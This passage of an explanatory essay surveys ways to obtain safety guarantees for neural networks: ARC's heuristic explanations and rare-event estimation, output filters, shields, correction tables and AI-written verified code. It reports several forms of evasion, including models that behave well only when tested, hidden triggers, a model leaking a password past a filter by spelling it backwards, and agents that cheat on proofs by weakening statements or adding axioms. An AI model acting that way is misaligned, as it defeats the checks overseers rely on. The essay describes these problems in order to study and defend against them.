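Instead of a proof, ARC proposes a heuristic explanation, which is an estimate based on the assumption that there is no structure beyond what somebody has pointed out. For example, assuming that the signs of the small deviations are random gives a much smaller total than a proof has to allow for. If somebody later discovers that the signs agree, the estimate changes. ARC wrote a heuristic explanation for the transformer that Gross and colleagues studied, and its estimates were much closer to the true accuracy than the proven bounds were.

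To compare explanations, ARC counts how much surprise they leave, measured in bits. Its example is a circuit with eight input bits that outputs "true" for all 256 possible inputs:

- With no explanation, each output could have been true or false, which makes 256 bits of surprise.
- If the explanation is that the last gate is an OR, noticing this costs 1 bit. An OR of two random inputs is true three-quarters of the time, so the 256 outputs now carry 256 × log₂(4/3), or about 106 bits. The total is about 107.
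- The full explanation is that one half of the circuit computes the exact opposite of the other half, and "A or not A" is always true. Describing the matching gates costs 23 bits, and no surprise remains.

The full explanation is a proof, but the one about the OR gate isn't, because it makes the behaviour less surprising without ruling out a "false" somewhere. ARC wants to use gradient descent to search for explanations with a low total while training the network.

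### Does every surprising behaviour have an explanation?

ARC's programme assumes there is an explanation to find. The mathematician Timothy Gowers has proposed that apparently outrageous coincidences in mathematics always happen for a reason. ARC's *A computational no-coincidence principle* turns this idea into a precise conjecture about reversible circuits, which never give the same output for two different inputs.

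The circuit maps 3n bits to 3n bits. The coincidence is that no input ending in n zeros gives an output ending in n zeros. If n is 10, about a million inputs end in ten zeros. If the circuit scrambled its inputs at random, each of these would have a 1 in 1,024 chance of giving an output that also ends in ten zeros, so about 1,000 of them should do so. The chance that none does is around 1 in 10^445. But a circuit that flips every bit has this property for an obvious reason, since it turns the final zeros into ones.

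The computational no-coincidence conjecture holds that there is a polynomial-time checker that reads a circuit and an explanation, such that:

- for every circuit with the property, some explanation of polynomial length makes the checker accept;
- for 99% of random reversible circuits, no explanation makes it accept.

The property resembles a safety requirement because it forbids a certain kind of input from leading to a certain kind of output. Deciding whether a circuit has it is at least as hard as showing that a logic puzzle has no solution. For any circuit D that answers yes or no, one can build a reversible circuit that leaves its last n bits alone when D answers yes and flips them when D answers no. This reversible circuit has the property exactly when D never answers yes.

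If the checker had to reject every circuit that lacks the property, any explanation it accepted would be a proof. Every circuit with the property would then have a short proof, which would imply that NP equals coNP, and most complexity theorists doubt that. ARC instead lets the checker accept some circuits that lack the property, provided it rejects nearly all random circuits.

Those mistakes can be substantial. Among circuits that leave their first n bits unchanged and scramble the other 2n at random, about 37% have the property by chance. The checker must accept all of these, but it may have no way to tell them from the other 63%. ARC therefore expects it to accept some circuits that lack the property, so an accepted explanation makes the property plausible but doesn't guarantee it.

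Applying the conjecture to neural networks requires a class of networks whose outputs for different inputs are nearly independent, because a property is an outrageous coincidence only if random objects would almost never have it. Dunbar and Aaronson (2025) proved that very wide random networks have nearly independent outputs exactly when the activation function is nonlinear and averages zero over a bell curve of inputs (cited in Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026, *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*). ReLU doesn't average zero because it is never negative, but subtracting about 0.4 from it fixes this. The result identifies a suitable class of networks for the conjecture, but doesn't show that the conjecture is true.

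ARC suspects that the conjecture, if true, can't be proved from the standard axioms of mathematics, because a proof would have to show that no circuit has the property by pure luck. Paul Christiano, ARC's executive director, still called the existence of explanations a bet in *Returning to ARC* (2026), though he thinks it is very likely to succeed. He points out that mathematicians and physicists have eventually understood nearly every surprising result of this kind they have studied.

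### Explaining a network as it trains

Developers can't use an explanation that nobody can find, so ARC's *Competing with sampling* sets a more practical goal, the matching sampling principle. The usual way to estimate a network's average output is to run it on N random inputs and average the results. The principle is that every architecture has an estimator that, given the weights and a short explanation of them (no longer than roughly the size of the network), does at least as well as sampling in about the same time.

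The estimator also has to be "mechanistic". ARC has no formal definition of this, but the main idea is that the estimator never assumes that inputs it hasn't examined behave like those it has. Suppose a network outputs 1 on each of 100 random inputs, out of 2^n possible ones, and nothing known about its structure suggests an average other than 0. Ordinary sampling gives an estimate of 1. A mechanistic estimator counts only the 100 outputs it has examined and returns 100/2^n, which is almost zero, until somebody supplies a reason why the other outputs should also be 1. This requirement is meant for models that might behave well whenever anyone tests them.

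The principle as described so far allows an explanation that just contains the answer. ARC prevents this by requiring one explanation to help with a large family of questions, and by measuring the average error on questions drawn at random from that family.

The "train and explain" form is the one that resembles program and proof growing together. It holds that every training procedure has a matching explaining procedure that takes about as long. The explaining procedure has access to all of training's random choices, including the starting weights and the order of the examples, and it updates the explanation at each gradient step. Running both would roughly double the computation needed for training, which ARC considers a small sacrifice for avoiding a catastrophe.

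ARC gives an example of what a developer would gain. Suppose that a detector labels a model's output catastrophic only when three conditions are all true, and each is true for one input in a million. If an explanation shows that the conditions are independent, the probability of a catastrophe is

10^−6 × 10^−6 × 10^−6 = 10^−18.

Estimating the three probabilities separately takes about 3 million samples, a million for each. Waiting for all three conditions to be true at once would take about 10^18 samples. The 3 million samples give only rough estimates, because a million samples contain one case of each condition on average. With 100 times as many samples, each estimate would typically be within about 10% of the true value.

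The explanations can be as large and as hard for a person to read as the network itself, because only the estimator has to use them. They don't have to be checkable either. Suppose a training procedure tries many random networks and keeps one with an unusually high average output. The explaining procedure can observe this but may have no short way to demonstrate it afterwards. It records that the network was an unlucky choice, and the estimator has to rely on the record without being able to check it. Such an explanation is therefore not a certificate like a Lyapunov function, which a sound verifier can check no matter who supplied it.

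### Networks ARC can already handle

ARC has made the most progress on networks with random weights. It uses a method called cumulant propagation to work out the distribution of the numbers in each layer without running the network. Suppose a ReLU unit receives 3a + 4b, where a and b are independent random inputs that follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The sum has a standard deviation of 5, because 3² + 4² = 5². The average output of the ReLU is 5/√(2π), or about 1.995. Estimating this average to within about 0.01 would take roughly 85,000 random samples.

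Deeper layers are harder because ReLU outputs don't follow a bell curve and different units' outputs are related. The method therefore tracks cumulants, numbers that describe a distribution. The lower ones give averages, variances and how pairs of units vary together, and the higher ones measure how far the distribution departs from a bell curve. Tracking more of them gives a better estimate but takes more computing.

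Wu and colleagues proved that when high accuracy is needed, this method takes less computing than sampling for wide enough networks of fixed depth, by a factor that grows in proportion to the width. Their proof covers polynomial activation functions, but they tested ReLU networks. On networks with four hidden layers of 256 units, the method sometimes matched sampling's accuracy with less than a hundredth of the arithmetic. But its programs often took longer to run because the researchers hadn't optimised them.

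The results for rare events are more relevant to safety. The method estimated probabilities of around 2 in a million to within about 30%, using about as much arithmetic as 5,695 samples require. An event that rare would usually not appear in that many samples.

ARC acknowledges that its methods break down as networks get deeper. With eight hidden layers, the most elaborate version did worse than sampling. In 2026, ARC launched a public contest to improve the methods, and the first phase used networks with 32 layers of 256 units. *A Technique Census of Phase 1* (jamesrahenry, 2026), a participant's survey of the published entries, found that running the network on carefully chosen inputs beat the mechanistic methods. One mechanistic entry cut the error of a version of ARC's method by 77%, but its error was still nearly eight times that of a leading set of chosen inputs. Mechanistic calculations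 did help as a supplement when one team used them to correct an estimate from chosen inputs, which lowered its error by about 18%.

ARC itself said this was a difficult case. Wu and colleagues conjecture that the error depends on depth divided by width, raised to a power that increases with the number of cumulants tracked. The experiments where the method did well used 4 layers of 256 units, a ratio of 1/64, while the contest used 32 layers of 256 units, a ratio of 1/8. AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* announced a second phase with 16 layers of 1,024 units, which brings the ratio back to 1/64. Submissions closed in October 2026.

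There are far fewer results for trained networks. In *Low probability estimation*, a 2025 talk, Jacob Hilton of ARC reported that, for transformers with one to four layers, methods using the networks' internal workings estimated the probability of rare outputs better than naive sampling did. ARC has also made partial progress on networks with one very wide hidden layer where training changes only the final weights. Wu and colleagues used their estimates to train a network of width 8 to copy a random one of width 16. The method worked but was slightly less efficient than ordinary gradient descent, possibly because it has good guarantees only for random weights.

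ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* compares the programme to a proof by induction. Every network starts with random weights, so estimates for random networks are part of the base case. The inductive step would be a rule for updating the explanation after each step of gradient descent, and ARC doesn't have one yet. Training can make particular high-order cumulants important, and the current method would leave them out.

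### Could anyone find the explanations?

Christiano gives less than even odds that finding explanations for neural networks will be practical. He thinks it is worth trying because people who discover surprising mathematical facts by hand have usually been able to explain them by hand too. If explaining something is never much harder than finding it, gradient descent might also be able to find explanations for the networks it produces. But mathematicians often choose problems they hope to understand, while gradient descent doesn't favour networks that are easy to explain.

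Cryptography gives a reason to think studying the finished network won't be enough. Most cryptographers believe that a weaker form of obfuscation than the one Barak and colleagues ruled out is possible. It would make any two programs of the same size that compute the same function look alike to every efficient observer. If a network were obfuscated this way, someone studying its weights might learn nothing useful about how it works. One ARC researcher therefore wants to record each piece of structure as training adds it. This would help a developer who runs the training, but not someone who only downloads the finished weights.

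In 2026, the same researcher conceded that ARC didn't yet fully understand a single non-trivial example of finding structure and using it to improve an estimate, and said that continued failure would be "a huge red flag". Christiano puts the chance of achieving ARC's most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers unnecessary at about 10%. He thinks the work is worthwhile because success would greatly reduce the risk of AI taking over.

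### Rare failures and hidden connections

Even an accurate explanation of nearly everything a network does could miss a rare failure. In ARC's example, suppose that one input in a billion contains a trigger that makes all three conditions true at once. The real probability of a catastrophe is then about 10^−9, a billion times the estimate, but each condition's probability rises only from 1 in a million to 1.001 in a million. The estimate is correct only if the explanation includes the trigger, and there is only about a 0.3% chance that the trigger appears in the 3 million samples, where it could show that the explanation had missed it.

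The matching sampling principle wouldn't prevent this, because it guarantees only the accuracy of sampling. For an event of probability p, sampling N inputs typically gives an error of about √(p/N). If p is 10^−18 and N is a million, the error is about 10^−12, a million times p. ARC hopes estimators that match sampling on every network will do far better on trained ones, because trained networks have so much structure to exploit. The example with three conditions shows how large the gain could be, but the principle doesn't guarantee it.

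ARC also plans to train models to lower the estimated probability of catastrophe. Gradient descent could do this by making catastrophes rarer or by finding weights for which the estimate is too low. Training a controller with its Lyapunov function carries a similar risk, since the two networks may satisfy the Lyapunov conditions only at the states the search tries. A sound verifier would not certify such a result. ARC's plan has no equivalent final check, so the estimator would have to remain accurate while the model was being trained to lower its estimates.

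## Can the proof rest on a designed part instead of the network?

Developers can leave a trained network unproved and prove something about the system around it, much as a fuse protects a house's wiring even though nobody can predict what people will plug in. The designed part of the system may check the network's outputs, correct them or replace the network with an ordinary program.

### Filtering every output

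The simplest version is the output filter that Melo and colleagues suggest. It needs a judge, a function J that takes an input and an output and returns true if the output is acceptable. For each input i, the system takes three steps:

1. Run the network on i to get an output o.
2. Run J on i and o.
3. If J returns true, return o. Otherwise, return a default output that J accepts for i.

The system always returns an acceptable output, because it returns either a network output that J accepted or the default, which J also accepts. This proof doesn't depend on how the network works, so the guarantee holds for any weights, even those of a network trained to cause harm.

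The proof assumes that the network and J always finish running, and that the developer knows an acceptable default for every input. The cap that kept the one-weight model within its limit is a small filter of this kind, where J accepts outputs up to 10 and the default is 10. A chatbot's default could be a refusal to answer.

Melo and colleagues acknowledge that the main difficulty is writing the judge, J. Suppose a chatbot must never reveal a password. A J that searches each message for the password is easy to write, and the filter then guarantees that no message contains it. But the network could still spell the password backwards or give one letter per message. J would have to check the whole conversation to catch the second kind of leak. To catch every kind, it would have to detect anything from which a reader could work out the password, and nobody knows how to specify that.

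The developer could train a second network to act as J, but someone would then have to prove that this network accepts only harmless outputs.

A judge written for single outputs also doesn't cover an agent's whole run, and an agent without a step limit may never produce a final output to judge. Melo and colleagues suggest allowing only about 32 final states as well, few enough for specialists to examine each one.

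### Shields for systems that act

In reinforcement learning, a network learns by trial and error which actions earn a reward. A shield is a filter on the network's actions. It has to account for later consequences, because an action that is harmless now can make a later accident unavoidable.

Suppose a car is d metres from a wall and moves v metres per step. At each step, the network can raise the speed by 1, keep it or lower it by 1, and the car then moves at the new speed. A car that brakes at every step from a speed of 4 travels 3 + 2 + 1 = 6 metres before it stops. In general, it needs

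v(v − 1) / 2

metres. The shield allows an action only if the car will still have at least that much room afterwards.

If the car is 10 metres away at speed 4, accelerating would leave it 5 metres away at speed 5. It would then need 10 metres to stop, so the shield blocks the action. Keeping the same speed leaves it 6 metres away at speed 4, which is just enough room to stop, so the shield allows it. After that, the shield allows only braking.

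Braking is always possible when the car has enough room, because the formula includes the braking distance. So a car that starts with enough room still has enough after every step and never hits the wall, whatever actions the network chooses. The engineer can also use the shield during training, so the network never crashes the car while it learns.

This satisfies the strong reading of the by-construction reply because the specification is precise and a person designed the shield and knows why it works. As with a learned Lyapunov function, the proof covers only a model of the machine, so the car could still crash if ice doubled its stopping distance. The engineer must also determine which states are recoverable. One formula identifies them for the car, but a machine with many state variables may have far too many states to classify.

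### Proving one small fact about the network

A developer may also be able to make a system safe without overriding the network, by proving a modest property of it. Daggitt, Komendantskaya and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Neural-Cyber-Physical System Verification in the Interactive Theorem Prover of Your Choice*, divide the proof into two parts:

- The trained network has some property ψ.
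- If any controller with property ψ runs the system, the system is safe.

A neural network verifier proves the first statement. People prove the second in a proof assistant, without needing to know the network's weights.

In their example, a car drives along a straight road in a crosswind. The road extends 3 units on each side of the centre line. The network receives the previous and current sensor readings of the car's position, x₀ and x₁, and outputs a change in its sideways velocity. The wind can change by at most 1 per step, and each reading can be wrong by at most 0.25. The property ψ is that, when both readings lie between −3.25 and 3.25, the network's output differs from

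x₀ − 2x₁

by less than 1.25. If the readings are 0.5 and then 1, for example, the output must lie between −2.75 and −0.25.

When we put this into the equations for the car's motion, most of the terms cancel. The car's position after the next step is

e₀ − 2e₁ + w + δ,

where e₀ and e₁ are the errors in the two readings, w is the change in the wind and δ is the difference between the network's output and x₀ − 2x₁. The size of this sum is always less than

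0.25 + 0.5 + 1 + 1.25 = 3.

The car therefore stays on the road at the next step, and the same reasoning applies to every later step, so the proof covers a drive of any length. The verifier only needs to check one call to a two-input network. Daggitt and colleagues used the same approach to prove that a simulated medical device with a neural controller stays safe indefinitely.

A 2024 proposal called Guaranteed Safe AI would apply a similar division to AI in general. It requires a mathematical model of the world, a specification of acceptable effects on the world, and a verifier that produces a proof that the AI meets the specification in that model. For the car, the model of the world is a few lines of arithmetic. For a system that advises people, the model would have to include how people respond to the advice.

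*On Controllability of AI* (2020) quotes an objection from the AI researcher Ben Goertzel that such a proof might lose its relevance when physicists next revise their theories. The objection is weak for familiar machines, because it applies equally to any proof about a bridge or braking system. It is stronger for an AI that might act in ways nobody thought to include in the model.

### Correcting the network with a table

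If the developer already knows the right output for every input, the system can correct the network's mistakes instead of falling back on a default. Christensen, Stefani and colleagues do this for aircraft collision avoidance in *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026).

ACAS X, a new family of collision-avoidance systems, gives each possible piece of advice a score in each situation and chooses the one with the highest score. Engineers calculate the scores in advance, which produces hundreds of gigabytes of data. Even a table cut down about 180-fold needs at least 4 GiB of memory, while a current flight computer may have 512 MB. A small network can learn to reproduce such a table, but it makes some mistakes. Christensen and colleagues fix them with a "Safety Net":

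1. Train the network on every situation in the table.
2. Run the trained network on every situation and compare its advice with the table's.
3. Store the right advice for each situation that the network gets wrong.
4. In flight, round the actual situation to the nearest one in the table. Use the stored correction if there is one, and the network otherwise.

The combined system agrees with the whole table because, for each entry, either the network gave the right advice in step 2 or the system stores a correction. A badly trained network doesn't weaken this guarantee, but it requires more corrections.

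Christensen and colleagues tested the method on two simplified systems, HCAS, which advises pilots to turn, and VCAS, which advises them to climb or descend:

| System | Situations | Network is right | Size of networks | Size of corrections | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HCAS | 2.2 million | 99.65% | 3.22 MiB | 1.54 MiB | 4.76 MiB |
| VCAS | 36.5 million | 97.77% | 1.44 MiB | 221.40 MiB | 222.83 MiB |

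Christensen and colleagues compare these totals with the 4 GiB that a table needs, but that figure is for a much larger system. A plain list with one byte of advice for each situation would take about 2 MiB for HCAS and 35 MiB for VCAS, in each case less than the Safety Net. They estimate that they could shrink the VCAS Safety Net to about 20 MiB by storing the corrections more efficiently. These examples show that the guarantee works, but the network saves little or no memory in them.

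The method needs a finite reference that gives the right answer for every input, so that step 2 ends and people know which outputs to correct. In practice, pedestrian detection has neither a finite list of inputs nor a right answer for each one. A computer could still check the full horizontal collision-avoidance system, which would have about 1.2 billion situations in each of its parts.

The guarantee also covers only the situations in the table. For situations that fall between table entries, the advice depends on the rounding in step 4. An earlier Safety Net used verifiers to prove agreement across whole boxes of situations. This removes the gap but requires a proof about the network in each box.

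### Turning the network into a program

Tegmark and Omohundro would replace the network with ordinary code before deployment. They argue that neural networks are powerful because they are easy to train. Gradient descent can improve a network through many small changes to its weights, while a search through Python programs has to jump from one to another. Once training has found a good method, they expect ordinary code to run it just as efficiently.

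They suggest that an AI could write that code directly, or study a trained network and translate what the network has learned into code. Either way, people would decide on the specification with help from AI, and the finished program would come with a proof that it meets that specification.

The translation doesn't have to be exact. A developer who deploys the extracted program needs a proof about that program, and small differences from the network affect only how well it performs. By contrast, Ladner and Althoff's conclusions about their readable stand-ins applied to the language model only if the stand-ins behaved like it.

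*Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming* (2026) describes how two AI agents each translated a neural network into Python from its weights and specifications, without running it. The network plays the video game Breakout, and OpenAI's Astra model had written its weights. Both programs chose the same move as the network in all 49,189 game states tested, and they had the same average score of 502.9 over 1,000 games.

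But that network was unusually easy to translate, because Astra appears to have designed a strategy and then encoded it in the weights. Only 4% of the weights were in use, and the units that chose each move always switched fully on or off. A network trained by reinforcement learning on the same game used nearly all of its weights, most of them small. The result is therefore good evidence that AI can recover a program that someone encoded in a network, but much weaker evidence about networks trained by gradient descent.

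Translations of trained networks are more modest. *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026) reviews work with RASP, a programming language whose operations correspond to the parts of a transformer. Huang and colleagues recovered readable RASP programs from small transformers trained on algorithmic tasks. Another approach, Transformer Programs, restricts the architecture and training so that the trained network can always be converted into a program, which makes the translation part of the design.

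For larger transformers, *BlockCert* (2025) proposes replacing one block of layers at a time and attaching a certificate that a computer can recheck. The certificate records how closely the replacement matches the original on a chosen set of data, so it doesn't cover other inputs.

### When AI writes the program and the proof

Having an AI write the program directly avoids the translation, and this approach has progressed much faster. The 2025 Vericoding benchmark tested whether AI models could supply the missing code and proofs for a given specification. According to *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026), at least one model succeeded on 82.2% of the tasks in Dafny, a language with an automatic prover. The figure for Lean, which requires more explicit proofs, was 26.8%.

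Results from 2026 are better when the AI has a clear target. The system in *AxDafny* (2026) completed the proofs of 725 of 782 Dafny programs. In *Scaling Lean Theorem Proving for Real-World Code Verification*, Ganguly, Raghunathan and colleagues (2026) built a prover around Anthropic's Fable 5. It proved or disproved all 189 tasks in an established benchmark. On a harder set of statements about programs translated from Rust, it proved 1,054 of 2,000, with a limit of 30 minutes per statement. Some statements in that set are deliberately false, so even a perfect prover could not have proved them all.

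Whole projects are harder because their parts depend on one another. In *Vero*, Ye, Lou and colleagues (2026) asked AI agents to write the code for 43 projects and prove that it met every specification they were given. The best agent, using GPT-5.5, finished 27 projects within 90 minutes.

In five cases, an agent swapped a hard-to-verify algorithm for a simpler one of its own. With their own algorithms, the agents proved all 250 specifications for those projects, compared with 201 when they had to use the originals. The new versions were correct but less efficient. Dijkstra recommended choosing a program to suit its proof in this way, but here an AI agent made the choice. These swaps were rare. The agents usually settled on their code early and spent the rest of the time on the proofs.

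AI can now also verify some software that wasn't designed to be provable. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. Claude turned existing tests into specifications and proved that the programs have no memory errors on any input of up to 64 MB. The proofs total about 180 million lines, 900 times as many as seL4's, and the work uncovered hundreds of bugs. Some of these details come from a Russian news report, OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026).

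So verifying ordinary software after it is written can work well when labour is cheap enough. As with malicious software, the analyst can look for the programmer's reasons for writing the code that way, but a trained network may have no such reasons behind it.

### What did the AI prove?

A proof is only as useful as its specification, however good the prover, and specifications are the weakest part of AI-written code. *VeriContest* (2026) gave models programming problems in ordinary English. GPT-5.5 wrote correct code for 97.51% of them but an adequate specification for only 57.16%. When it had to write the specification, code and proof for the same problem, it succeeded on 6.76%. Proofs were the main obstacle in that test, but Ganguly and colleagues' later results suggest that they are getting easier.

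Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026), in *Verified but Vacuous*, found that the usual measure of success can hide this problem. They reproduced a published method for generating Dafny programs and ran it on a standard set of Python problems. The verifier accepted 99.1% of the programs, but 94.7% of those accepted had no postcondition, which states what must be true of the result. In those cases, the verifier confirmed basic facts, such as that the program finishes, but didn't check that it gives the right answer.

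A program can meet its postcondition and still be wrong. In one example from Vempaty and colleagues, the task is to return the largest number in a list, but the specification only requires the result to be at least zero. A program that always returns 0 meets this specification, even for the list 5, 3, 7. Their system requires every program to refer to a separate specification, but on two sets of Rust problems, 11.48% and 14.82% of its verified programs still failed hidden tests.

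Developers can sometimes avoid writing a new specification by using an existing program as the reference. In *Agentic Verified Optimization of Real-World Software* (2026), agents search for a faster version of a program and a proof that it is equivalent to the original. The new version then does whatever the old one did, including its mistakes. Like a Safety Net, this method works only if a trusted reference already exists.

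The AI must also be unable to change what it has to prove. Ganguly and colleagues list several ways for an agent to cheat, such as weakening the statement or adding a convenient axiom. Their system therefore fixes the statement in advance and accepts only approved axioms. This is a practical concern, since graders in Ye and colleagues' test rejected 14% of the best agent's unfinished specifications for cheating.

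For the same reason, Tegmark and Omohundro would let AI write the code and the proof but never the proof checker. A checker can be very simple, and they mention one for mathematical proofs that is only 300 lines of Python. Popular checkers are larger and can have bugs. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) mentions a bug that made Lean unsound, meaning Lean could accept a proof of something false.

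### Is it enough to prove what reaches the user?

In all these designs except Daggitt and colleagues', the network that produces the output stays unproved. Defenders can reply that only the behaviour that reaches the outside world needs a guarantee. The proof of seL4 assumes nothing about the engineers who wrote the kernel. If an AI supplies a program with a valid proof, the program's users don't need to know how the AI works or whether it is trying to help them.

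The proof checker is in effect a judge of the kind Melo and colleagues describe. The AI outputs a program with a proof, and by default nothing runs. The judge is easy to write because somebody has already stated precisely what the program must do.

This defence holds only if the AI has no other way to affect the world. A coding agent usually has access to files and tools while it works, and a proof about the finished program doesn't cover what the agent did with them. The developer also needs a secure sandbox, an isolated environment that limits the agent's actions. A sandbox is ordinary software, so engineers can build it to be provable.

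General assistants are a much harder case. People ask them for legal advice, help with essays and comfort after a death, and nobody can write a function that returns true exactly when such an answer is good. Replacing the assistant with a verified program wouldn't help, because verifying the program would require the same missing specification.

A developer can still filter particular actions. A bank could guarantee that its assistant never transfers more than £500 unless the customer confirms the payment. But the filter couldn't prevent the assistant from persuading the customer to confirm a payment they shouldn't make.

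Tegmark and Omohundro's answer is to protect the dangerous equipment as well as the AI. They want machines such as drones and DNA synthesisers to require proof that an action is allowed before carrying it out. This check would apply to any AI or person using the machine, so nobody would need to judge every conversation that came before. The rule is simple for some machines, such as a lock that opens only for the right key. But a DNA synthesiser limited to sequences that are safe for humans would need a precise rule for which sequences are safe, and biologists don't have one.
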